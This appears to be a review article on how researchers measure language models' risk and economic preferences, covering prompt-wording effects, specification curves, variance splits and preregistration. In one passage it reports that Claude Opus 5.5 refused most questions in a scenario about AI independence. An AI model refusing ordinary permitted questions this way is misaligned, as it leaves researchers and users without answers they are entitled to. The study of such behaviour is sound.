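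The researchers tried to correct the biases by telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 points. For the three questions based on prospect theory, they then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers fell by 29 points, and the share of human-like answers rose by 20. The models followed the description of the bias despite the instruction, much as other models copied people's reported preferences in the currency experiment.

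Later models have not continued the trend toward human preferences in every respect. People are usually cautious about gambles such as a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens, but OpenAI's models became less cautious about this gamble from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. This evidence covers only one gamble and one developer, but it means the 2024 trend can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

### A human bid for an infinite gamble

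The St. Petersburg game shows how a language model can arrive at a human-like answer in a different way than people do. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payoff, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The average is therefore infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play.

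In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for the most they would pay. Most answered without extended reasoning. The median bid was $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at temperature 0.7, and only two or three models named an infinite sum. On this evidence, the models look as cautious as people.

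The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the average payoff to $21. At temperature 0, 25 of the models bid this average, and 26 did at temperature 0.7. According to research on people, bids should instead have stayed low or fallen once the enormous prizes were removed.

These bids are inconsistent as well as unlike people's. The limited game never pays more than the unlimited one, so nobody should pay more for it. At temperature 0.7, at least 14 of the 28 models bid $10 or less for the unlimited game, and all but two bid $21 for the limited one. At least 12 models therefore bid more than twice as much for the limited game. The models probably calculated a bid when the calculation had a finite answer, and otherwise gave the sort of number that people give.

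The models also departed from human behaviour when the game changed in other ways. Thirteen of the 28 models bid nearly all their money when the prompt gave the player $100 or $10,000. A player who pays close to $10,000 gets the money back about once in 8,000 games. When the prompt assigned occupations with average pay from about $37,000 to $235,000 a year, only four to six models bid steadily more as income rose, which is what the researchers expected people to do.

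Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like responses across the four changes and 28 models from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 responses stayed in the same category. Huang and colleagues based their description of human behaviour on earlier research and did not ask people the same questions, so these counts are less certain than the inconsistency between the two games, which can be seen without a human benchmark.

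### Observations that separate the explanations

The effect of the prompt should fade as the options become more unequal if the model has a preference, and stay the same if it has none. This holds whether the interference comes from human-like shortcuts or from a mechanical bias. Order effects in the portfolio choices were concentrated near indifference, which rules out the claim that those models had no preferences about portfolios. The answer varies by model and task, though. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought whichever product it saw first, so the no-preference account is correct for that kind of shopping.

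We can judge whether a model's bias resembles a human one by comparing their directions. Gain and loss wording shifted all six models' choices in the same direction as it shifts people's. In the test with two browser tabs, however, option order affected most models but hardly affected people. Researchers who use models to stand in for people could perhaps expect a realistic framing effect, but not a realistic order effect.

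A model that shows a bias in the same direction as people is still weak evidence of bounded rationality if it could have read about the bias. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets would make a stronger test with new amounts and an unfamiliar setting, so that a model could not recall the published result. A model that chose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot would then show the human pattern. It should also respond as people do when the experimenter changes the size of the large prize, since Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by proposing that people start from that number when they set a price.

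Finally, a preference should show up under more than one way of asking. When models valued hotel rooms, flights and flats by two methods, the amounts often disagreed but the favoured offer rarely changed. This supports the idea that the models have an underlying order of preference but express it in unreliable amounts. In the portfolio study, the estimated attitude to risk changed little with the wording for Gemma 4 (31B) and Qwen 3 (8B), so it makes sense to speak of a preference that the prompt distorts. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the estimate collapsed when the sentences were turned into a list. The formula gives an estimate for Llama under any wording, but that estimate reflects the prompt at least as much as the model.

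## Designs that test many prompts at once

Researchers have to vary the prompt to learn how much of an estimate comes from the model and how much from the prompt. Many experiments instead repeat a single prompt, as Bini and colleagues did with their classic questions. Repetition gives a more precise estimate only of how the model answers that prompt.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Suppose that a model chooses the safer of two funds 60% of the time, averaged over all reasonable wordings of the question, and that the rate differs between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.) If a researcher tries P wordings and runs each one n times, the standard error of the estimated average is

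$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{Pn}}$$

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings, here 0.10, and σ_r is the standard deviation of a single answer, about 0.49 for a 60–40 choice. For 1,000 runs of one wording, the second term alone gives 1.5 points. The researcher would report that figure, because nothing in the data reveals the first term. The true standard error is 10.1 points. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 50 wordings brings it down to 2.1.

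The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about experiments on people. If readers recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, and the analysis treats the readers as a sample but the words as fixed, a significant result means that new readers would probably show the same difference on those 40 words. It does not mean that nouns are faster in general, because another 20 nouns might have been slow. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often such analyses give false positives. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave them at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5% could give a false positive in half of all experiments.

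Clark's remedy was to compute one test statistic across readers, F₁, and another across words, F₂, and combine them:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

In tests of a language model, runs take the place of readers. As the number of runs increases, F₁ grows without limit and the combined statistic approaches F₂, which depends on how many wordings the researcher tried and how much they differ. After enough runs, the test improves only if the researcher adds new wordings.

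### Reporting every defensible version

Prompt wording is one of many choices that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, which repeats a study's analysis on every data set that reasonable ways of processing the data could produce. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) turned a similar idea into a graph and a statistical test. A specification is one complete set of choices. The researcher lists the specifications that are justified, valid and not duplicates of one another, runs them all, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. A panel below the curve marks the choices behind each estimate. If the marks for one choice cluster at one end, that choice affects the estimate.

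*IPMAN* (2026), a paper about drawing such graphs, distinguishes two ways of reading them. An estimate-centric reader treats the spread of results as the finding, while a specification-centric reader wants to know which choices matter. The purest example of the first is the economist Edward Leamer's 1983 extreme bounds analysis, which looks only for the smallest and largest estimates. Scholars tend to prefer the second, but *IPMAN* argues that the usual graphs are poorly suited to it. For example, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran an earlier social-science study in 960 ways, some using language models as classifiers, and needed six separate plots to show the results.

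The specification-centric reading, which focuses on how each feature of a prompt changes the results, suits language models better than reporting the range of estimates. Anyone can widen that range by adding a few strange prompts, so it depends on which prompts the researcher thinks to include. A developer can act on a finding that a compact list makes a model bolder than full sentences do.

Experiments on language models also make it easy to search for a desired result, because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, while another version of an experiment on people requires more participants and more money. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model family, the system prompt, how far the anchor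 was from a sensible answer, how the prompt presented the anchor, the question asked and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative, where answers moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

Some of that spread is legitimate, though, because a more distant anchor is a different stimulus and two model families may really differ. The 2,430 versions mix arbitrary choices with differences a scientist would want to discover, so the width of the curve exaggerates how much the effect depends on arbitrary choices. A design for testing prompts should separate the two kinds of variation.

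### Crossing the changes that should not matter

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recommends the safer of two portfolios more often when the client is about to retire. Retirement is the treatment, because it is a good reason to choose differently. The researcher then lists the features that should make no difference, such as the order of the portfolios (two versions), which portfolio gets which letter (two), the wording (six) and the answer format (three). Crossing these features means building every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 72 arrangements. Each arrangement comes with and without the sentence about retirement, for 144 prompts, and 20 runs of each make 2,880 replies for every pair of portfolios. Each arrangement gives one estimate of the effect, which is the difference in how often the model recommends the safer portfolio with and without that sentence.

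Varying one feature at a time would take fewer prompts, but it would miss how features combine. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed how much these combinations matter, using similarity judgments instead of choices about money. They gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They varied five prompt features, each with two versions, in every combination, and applied the resulting 32 prompts to 180 triplets of sets. An unbiased model would pick the first-listed option half of the time and the option labelled B half of the time.

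| Prompts included | Chose the first-listed option | Chose B over C |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 74.3% |
| Letters as labels | 53.6% | 74.3% |
| Symbols as labels | 73.4% | not applicable |
| Asked which set is closer | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Asked which set is farther | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| No explanation requested | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| Explanation requested | 58.3% | 69.5% |

When symbols such as % and * replaced letters as labels, GPT-4 chose the first-listed option 73% of the time, up from 54%. A test for label bias alone would miss this, since GPT-4 preferred one symbol to the other just 54% of the time. The most biased prompt was also the most natural one, with labels in alphabetical order and a question about the closer set. GPT-4 chose B 91.7% of the time with that prompt.

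Prompts affected other models differently. Llama 3.1 showed the most order bias with a prompt that used symbols, choosing the first option in 99.4% of cases. Asking for an explanation reduced order bias in GPT-4 but increased it in the older GPT-3. Brucks and Toubia conclude that no prompt is neutral and that searching for the least biased one may be futile, because the next model will react differently.

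Averaging over the whole grid removed the order and label biases, as counterbalancing should, but averaging does not work for every feature. Averaging the answers to a question about the closer set and a question about the farther set does not give the answer to a neutral question, and an average over six wordings may not hold for other wordings.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle replies that contain no usable answer. Brucks and Toubia dropped the 5.4% of cases in which GPT-4 failed to complete the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares models prompted directly with the same models working inside a scaffold of extra structure, included this decision in its specification curve. The curve combined three choices of benchmarks, three of models and two ways of handling unreadable replies (counting them as unsafe or leaving them out), which gave 18 specifications.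 A further curve had 384 specifications. Researchers running economic experiments face the same choice whenever a model refuses to pick a letter. For instance, Wang and Zhang's count of votes for the risky option would have been higher for Claude's models if they had left refusals out.

### Sorting the estimates and testing the whole curve

The portfolio study's 21 risk-aversion estimates, one for each combination of seven models and three wordings, form a small specification curve when sorted by size. They range from 0.0002 to 0.0114, with a median of 0.0044. The three largest all come from the original wording, each from a different model. This pattern is hard to see in the usual table, which lists the estimates by model.

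The curve also shows how often each conclusion holds when the wording changes. The 0.0046 in the table is the value above which a chooser prefers the safer portfolio in the earlier example.

| Conclusion | How often it holds |
|---|---|
| The risk-aversion parameter is above zero | 21 of 21 estimates |
| The parameter is above 0.0046 | 9 of 21 estimates |
| One model of a pair is more cautious than the other under all three wordings | 9 of 21 pairs |
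| Ministral 3 (8B) is the most cautious model | 1 of 3 wordings |

Buchanan and Foster's claim that these models are risk-averse is well supported, although Llama 3.1 (8B)'s estimate under the compact wording is barely larger than its standard error. Their claim that risk aversion varies by developer is less well supported, because 12 of the 21 comparisons between models reverse under at least one wording.

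For an experiment with a treatment, such as the sentence about retirement, the researcher must also check whether chance could have produced the whole curve. With 72 estimates and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 3.6 significant estimates on average. But the estimates share a model and a set of portfolios, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the number could easily be 0 or 15. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore build the baseline from the data. They shuffle the treatment labels at random, which makes the true effect zero, recompute the entire curve, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the real curve has a more extreme median than 95% of the shuffled curves, or a larger number of significant estimates in one direction, chance is unlikely to explain the result. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a tutorial from HBS RCS at Harvard Business School, notes that the test does not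 require every specification to be significant.

If a permutation test shuffles a language model's individual replies, its baseline contains only sampling noise. With enough runs, a quirk of two or three wordings will then pass as an effect, which is the mistake Clark described. Shuffling whole wordings avoids it. For each wording, the researcher either keeps the labels "with retirement" and "without retirement" or swaps them for all the replies at once. Six wordings allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of kept and swapped labels. If all six wordings show an effect in the same direction, only two of the 64 combinations are that uniform, the one with all six kept and the one with all six swapped, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five wordings it is 2/32, or 0.06. A design with fewer than six wordings therefore cannot pass a two-sided 5% test of this kind, however many times the researcher runs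 each prompt.

### Splitting the variation between model and prompt

A curve shows that estimates differ, and a variance split shows where the differences come from. Each of the 21 estimates is a sum of four parts:

$$\beta_{mp} = \bar\beta + a_m + b_p + c_{mp}$$

Here β̄ is the average of all 21 estimates, a_m is how far the average for model m lies from β̄, b_p is the same for prompt p, and c_mp, the interaction, is the remainder. Ministral's estimate under the original wording, 0.0114, is the sum of 0.0048 for the overall average, 0.0019 because Ministral is more cautious than average, 0.0015 because the original wording makes models more cautious than average, and 0.0032 specific to this combination. The shares come from squaring a_m, b_p and c_mp for each estimate, adding up each kind of square over all 21 estimates, and dividing each sum by the total of the three.

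| Estimates included | Model | Wording | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Without Ministral 3 (8B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Without the original wording | 38% | under 1% | 62% |

The interaction is half of the total, so wordings affect different models differently, and no single correction for a wording would work for all of them. If the interaction were zero, a new wording would move every model's estimate by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. The interaction part of an estimate is typically about 0.0017, which is too large to be noise given standard errors of at most 0.0004.

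Even the model's 30% share overstates how much the models differ in general, because with only three wordings, a model's average still contains a good deal of its particular reactions to those three. If no model were more cautious than any other across wordings in general, the interaction between model and wording would still make the models account for about 25% of the variation. The standard test, which treats the wordings as a sample in Clark's sense, compares the variation between models with the interaction. The ratio is 1.2, and it would have to be about 3 to be significant at 5%. So these data do not establish that the seven models differ in caution beyond the three prompts tested.

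The five models in the second row do pass, with a ratio of 8.1 against a threshold of 3.8. But the other two were left out because their estimates are unstable, and specification curves are meant to expose this kind of dropping cases after seeing the results. A fairer reading is that only five of the seven models seem to have a measurable attitude to risk in this task.

*EconEvals* got a far more reassuring result from the same kind of calculation. Its test of patience gives each model an implied annual interest rate. To check the test's robustness, it added a sentence giving the user's name to the prompt and tried 36 names on six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, names explained 0.31%, and interaction and noise made up the remaining 1.8%. Names with no effect would still account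 by chance for about a sixth of the variation that the model does not explain, or 0.35%, so the observed 0.31% is about what one would expect if the names did not matter.

The study concludes that changes to the prompt have little impact. The evidence supports this for names. Every version kept the same sentences, the same options and the same request to reason before choosing, and the design cancelled the effect of option order by reversing it in half of the repetitions. None of the changes that moved the portfolio estimates was on the list. (The study also describes the waiting time in this check as one month in one place and one year in another, which matters little for the comparison.)

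The choice of models also affects the variance shares. In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an implied interest rate of 11.3%, and the other five models were between 3.8% and 6.8%. One model so far from the rest makes the share attributed to the model large almost regardless of the prompts, so variance shares are poor for comparing studies. A more useful figure is the spread between prompts in the unit of the estimate, such as percentage points of interest, next to the difference between models that the study is meant to detect.

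In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented city names, where no answer is right. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" to produce 50 prompts. They used each prompt on 200 pairs in both orders, which gave 20,000 comparisons per model for each type of item. The five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 (35B), shared some preferences, including one for larger numbers, which they chose 70% to 79% of the time.

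Blumer and colleagues split the variation into parts due to the prompt, the pair on offer, and noise. The prompt's share ranged from 1.3% for Gemini 3 Flash on cities to 19.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on numbers. Noise made up 51% to 92%, because each comparison ran only once at temperature 1. With noise excluded, the prompt accounts for 4% to 70% of the variation, and for about two-thirds or more in three of the five models on numbers. The 20% and 50% shares in the portfolio data contain almost no noise, so they should be compared with these larger figures. Blumer and colleagues write that prompts matter more than noise would explain for nearly all combinations of model and subject. The two exceptions in their table are both for Gemini 3 Flash.

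### Who decides which prompts ask the same question

A variance split or a curve is only as informative as the set of prompts tested. Changing names explained 0.31% of the variance, while using three versions of a portfolio question explained 20%, plus a large interaction. Including a prompt such as "You are a reckless gambler" would raise the share further, but that would not be a failure of the model.

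When a language model writes the paraphrases, the experimenter no longer chooses the wording, but a paraphrase can still change the question. One of Blumer and colleagues' 50 prompts asks which of two names, cities or numbers the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a sorting task and nearly always named the option that comes first in alphabetical or numerical order. This prompt also produced the most consistent choices, judged by the share of comparisons that contradict the best single ranking of the options. For numbers, that share was 0.2%, compared with about a third when the prompt asked which number the model would "personally fancy". A researcher who picked the prompt with the most consistent answers would therefore have picked one that does not measure preference.

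In an earlier set of comparisons between names, single prompts other than the sorting prompt contradicted the best ranking in 10% to 28% of cases, while a majority vote of all 50 prompts contradicted it in 7%. This is the best argument for a prompt ensemble, in which many prompts ask the same question and the answers are analyzed together. Each wording affects the answer differently, so pooling the answers makes it easier to see what they have in common. The argument assumes that the prompts do all ask the same question.

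McKenzie and colleagues' idea of information equivalence suggests a rule for choosing prompts. Two prompts belong in the same ensemble if a reader would learn the same facts about the options and the client from both. People can judge this before any model answers. Even prompts that differ only in which of the 36 names they use may fail this rule, because a name hints at the user's gender. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave men and women different interest rates, and the difference was in the same direction as in surveys of people. Whether that counts as noise, bias or use of information depends on what the reader thinks an assistant should infer from a name.

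After choosing the prompts, the researcher has to weight them. Equal weights give more influence to whichever kind of prompt has more versions on the list. The portfolio estimates show how easily the choice of weights can change a conclusion. When the three wordings count equally, Ministral is the most cautious model, at 0.0067, ahead of Gemma 2 (9B) at 0.0065. But two of the wordings use full sentences and one is a compact list. If the two sentence wordings share half the weight and the list gets the other half, Gemma 2 comes first, at 0.0065 against Ministral's 0.0061. Neither scheme is wrong, so a sound report would give both results or say that the top place is undecided.

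Bernheim and Rangel's rule accepts a ranking only if no wording contradicts it. The rule doesn't require weighting the wordings, but a single prompt can rule out a ranking. Nine of the 21 pairs of models keep their order under three wordings, and adding a fourth could lower that number but not raise it. With 50 paraphrases, including one that asks for alphabetical order, the rule would accept very few rankings.

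### Choosing prompts by what they predict

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, look for prompts that make a model imitate people, and select them by whether they predict behaviour in situations other than those used to choose them. They warn that a prompt can overfit. If people playing a dictator game with $20 give away between $6 and $9, a model told "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will reproduce those gifts perfectly but will be useless when the pot is $5. A model told "you are self-interested but fair" may fit the $20 game no better, but it could also work in the $5 game. Holding back part of the data from the $20 game would not tell the two prompts apart, because both would fit that part too, so the test has to use a different game.

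Manning and Horton restrict the candidates to prompts that express a theory of the behaviour in question, find the mixture of those prompts that best matches human data from one game, and check the mixture on related games. They tested this method with GPT-4o on a game in which each player requests an amount between 11 and 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. The theory-based prompts described players who think a certain number of steps ahead. For comparison, they also used prompts with no theory behind them, such as historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types and instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people well in one version of the game but failed in others. The theory-based mixture continued to match people well and cut prediction error by 53% to 73% in four new games.

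In a larger test, Manning and Horton combined variations in the rules into 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. The mixture, fixed months before these games existed, assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people made as GPT-4o did without instructions. It also beat game theory's standard equilibrium by a factor of 1.38. The study applies Clark's logic by defining the population of games first and sampling from it at random, so the margins of error apply to all 883,320.

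A researcher can test a random sample of prompts instead of every possible one. If a grid of wordings, orders, labels and formats has 100,000 combinations, testing a random 500 will give an estimate of the average and spread of results for the whole grid. The estimate doesn't cover wordings outside the grid.

The selection rule is harder to borrow. Manning and Horton used human data to choose between prompts that told the model to behave in different ways and were never meant to be equivalent. No such data exist for a model's own attitude to risk, and the nearest substitute is the model's behaviour in other tasks. A wording of the portfolio question could be given more weight if the risk-aversion parameter it yields predicts the same model's choices about insurance or lotteries. Buchanan and Foster estimated the parameter in only one task, so nobody can yet say which of their three wordings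 predicts best.

### Writing the plan down first

These choices let researchers keep adjusting the list of prompts until the curve looks right. Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister experiments on AI agents by publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data, as psychologists and economists increasingly do for experiments on people. Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, the full text of every prompt, the rule for handling refusals and unreadable replies, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. For hosted models they also give the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

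The most useful item to disclose may be the history of the pilot runs. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen it because it gave the expected result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse data on their own, similarly calls for researchers to disclose their exact prompts as they do their code and data. It also suggests giving many AI analysts the documented parts of a published study and having each rerun it independently. The spread of their results would show how much the original study left open.

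Preregistration would have stopped the dropping of two awkward models from the variance split, but it would not have widened a narrow list of prompt variations, since researchers can register a plan to vary 36 names and follow it exactly. Reviewers of such a plan would do well to ask first for the missing variations, including a second answer format, a compact version of the question, and at least six wordings that someone other than the experimenter has judged to mean the same.

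## From one prompt in the laboratory to varied prompts in use

Many different preferences can produce a CCEI of 1 on one set of budget questions, so the score is a poor guide to how a model will choose elsewhere. A bank that wants to predict how a model will advise its customers also needs to know how the advice changes with the prompts that customers and the bank's own software send.

Conditions in use differ from those in the laboratory. The model reads the developer's system prompt first. A long conversation may follow, along with web pages, output from other programs and personal stories unrelated to the decision. One choice can change which options are offered next, and the provider may replace the model without telling anyone.

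Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly one at a time. Cook and colleagues moved a character description between the system prompt and the user's message, and *Utility Engineering* placed its questions after long software logs. The shopping experiments put choices inside web pages, and in one of them, an update reversed a shopping agent's position bias. Experiments on specific cases, irrelevant context and linked decisions more closely resemble an adviser's daily work.

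### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models follow in particular cases the principles they endorse in general. They wrote 23 general questions, each setting one principle against another, such as taking the higher average return against avoiding risk. They asked each question in ten paraphrases and counted how often the model endorsed each principle. They then gave the model specific situations, changing one detail at a time, such as the odds or the model's role, and counted how often its choice of A or B followed the same principle. The gap is the difference between the two rates:

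$$D = \left|\,\Pr(\text{principle} \mid \text{situations}) - \Pr(\text{principle})\,\right|$$

A model that endorses caution in nine of ten paraphrases but takes the cautious option in five of ten situations has a gap of 0.4. The table gives the average gaps for two older models.

| Questions about | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (6 questions) | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Fairness (5 questions) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
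| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

On one of the risk questions, GPT-4.1's gap was 1, so its choices always contradicted the principle it had stated.

The fairness gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference than they look. If a model favoured a principle half of the time in both settings, and each rate came from ten answers, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.18. GPT-4.1's risk gap is too large for chance to explain. Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, but these figures are unreliable. For one risk question, they report a divergence of 0.000 for Gemini, which would require the two rates to be equal, yet the gap between them is 0.31.

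The general and specific questions are also not always equivalent. For example, one general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, while the specific version asks the model to choose between two women as a man called Peter. A model's answer about people in general can differ from its choice as Peter without contradiction. Gaps between the two answers are therefore poor evidence of inconsistent preferences, but they are a good reason not to predict a model's choices from the principles it endorses.

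### Irrelevant pictures before an investment

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether irrelevant context changes the financial choices of eight OpenAI models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families. Each model played 100 games of six rounds, with its chat history in view throughout each game. In every round it chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. The stock was either good or bad for the whole game, and a good stock gained 75% of the time while a bad one gained 25% of the time. The model saw the stock's result after each choice, so it could work out which kind it had.

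The right answer follows from two steps. If the stock has gained *k* times in *n* rounds, the probability that it is good is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}$$

and its average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. That is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 0.8. After one gain in one round, p is 0.75 and the bond is better. After two gains in two rounds, p is 0.9 and the stock is better.

Before each choice, the model looked at a picture of something like a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions said that the picture was unrelated to the investment. After the choice and the result, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

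The models bought the stock more often when they were shown more cheerful pictures. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. There are nine steps from the bottom group to the top, so the total difference is about 15 points. The headline figure of 16.8 points mistakenly counts ten steps. Pictures about financial markets had the largest effect, but sports and weather pictures also had an effect.

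The models' probability estimates barely changed with the pictures and stayed close to the correct values, so the models could estimate the odds. It is less clear that they could identify the right choice, because that required working out the 0.8 threshold, and they could reply only "stock" or "bond". They bought the stock far more often than their own estimates justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures or told them to base the choice on their estimate alone. The irrelevant pictures changed the models' choices but don't explain why the models took too much risk overall.

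Timing may also partly explain why the estimates were sound but the choices were distorted. In the main experiment, the investment question came soon after the picture and the probability question came later. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the picture shifted that answer too, but only slightly. Irrelevant material may affect whichever question comes closest to it.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use the same separation to infer what a model values. They ask for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate how bad each kind of error would have to be for that decision to be the best one. In Zheng's game, a model that puts p at 0.7 and buys the stock gives up a sure $3 for an average of $2. Either it is risk-seeking or it has not calculated the average, and a risk questionnaire would not reveal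 which.

The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models than in the older ones. Context also matters less when the prompt states the decision rule. Chun and Elkins's mortgage applications gave a credit threshold, whereas Zheng's models had to find the threshold themselves.

Zheng also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini on invented text. A copy trained on good financial news bought the stock 59% of the time, and a copy trained on bad news bought it 34% of the time. Copies trained on cheerful and angry restaurant reviews bought it 51% and 42% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from a single trained copy, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training. Still, a company that trains a model on its customer reviews could unintentionally change how much risk the model takes, and a test run before the training would not detect the change.

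### From one gamble to other stakes and settings

Three of four current models gave steady answers to Mikaelson and colleagues' 20-token gamble. The researchers also tested whether models' attitudes to risk stay the same for larger sums. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average payout, and the averages ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows what share of the average each model would give up for a sure payment.

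| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

Although GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were stable across wordings, it grew more cautious with larger sums. This is reasonable, and people do it too, but someone who tests the model on $10 and then gives it a $10 million fund will get a more cautious manager than the test suggested.

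Five of the nine models tested also chose differently depending on who received the money. Kimi K3 treated the 20-token gamble as worth 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person. Claude Opus 5's valuation fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50.

Realistic stories changed the models' choices unevenly. Across 13 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always took the option with the higher average, but both became strongly cautious when choosing between a projected 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2% for a teachers' pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the scenarios, including ones about how much independence an AI system should have.

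Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused to answer so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their comparisons. In the scenario about independence, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests, so there was no sign in its results that the next version would refuse so often.

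Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own, such as whether it would cheat on a task or break safety rules. They leave that test to future work. The caution matters because their gambles all had stated, even odds, so a model could choose by arithmetic, whereas an agent deciding whether to sign a contract or spend a client's budget seldom knows the odds.

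### Comparing a questionnaire with a longer task

The direct way to check whether a laboratory result holds in use is to measure the same model in both settings. Predicting its answers to more questions of the same kind is not enough. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the pairwise choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. Those were also pairwise comparisons, so the 94% does not measure how the models behave in other tasks.

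Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, went further from the original question in stages. They ranked 72 possible recipients of donations by asking five unnamed frontier models which they preferred. They then asked the same models, in separate conversations, for advice and for work:

| Later task | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
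|---|---|
| Advise a user which of two recipients to give to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Answer reading questions that earn money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear relation in two |
| Complete long tasks with tools | No effect found |

The first row is not surprising, because asking for advice on where to give is almost the same as asking the original question. The last row is partly good news, because a model should work equally hard whoever benefits. But the result also means that a preference can show up reliably in recommendations without affecting how well the model does a task.

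*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the closest test with money. The researchers gave Gemma 4 (31B), Muse Glimmer (30B) and Qwen3.8 (27B) fifteen sets of one-off choices about money, fairness and the environment. The models also played three games lasting one to five rounds, with ten tokens to spend in each round and a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. From each setting, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment.

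In the one-off choices, all three models valued a token for the other person about as much as a token for themselves, but in every game they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Suppose that each token put into a common project returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, ignoring any effect on the environment. A player who weighs both payoffs equally gains 0.2 per token contributed (half of −0.4 plus half of 0.8), while a player who cares only about its own payoff loses 0.4. The one-off choices would therefore wrongly predict that the models contribute in such a game.

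Poor planning does not fully explain the gap, because predictions based on the one-off choices still underestimated how much the models kept for themselves in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. Estimates from one game usually matched those from another game better than estimates from the questionnaire did, particularly for the weights on money and the environment. However, Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so some of the difference between settings may come from the wording.

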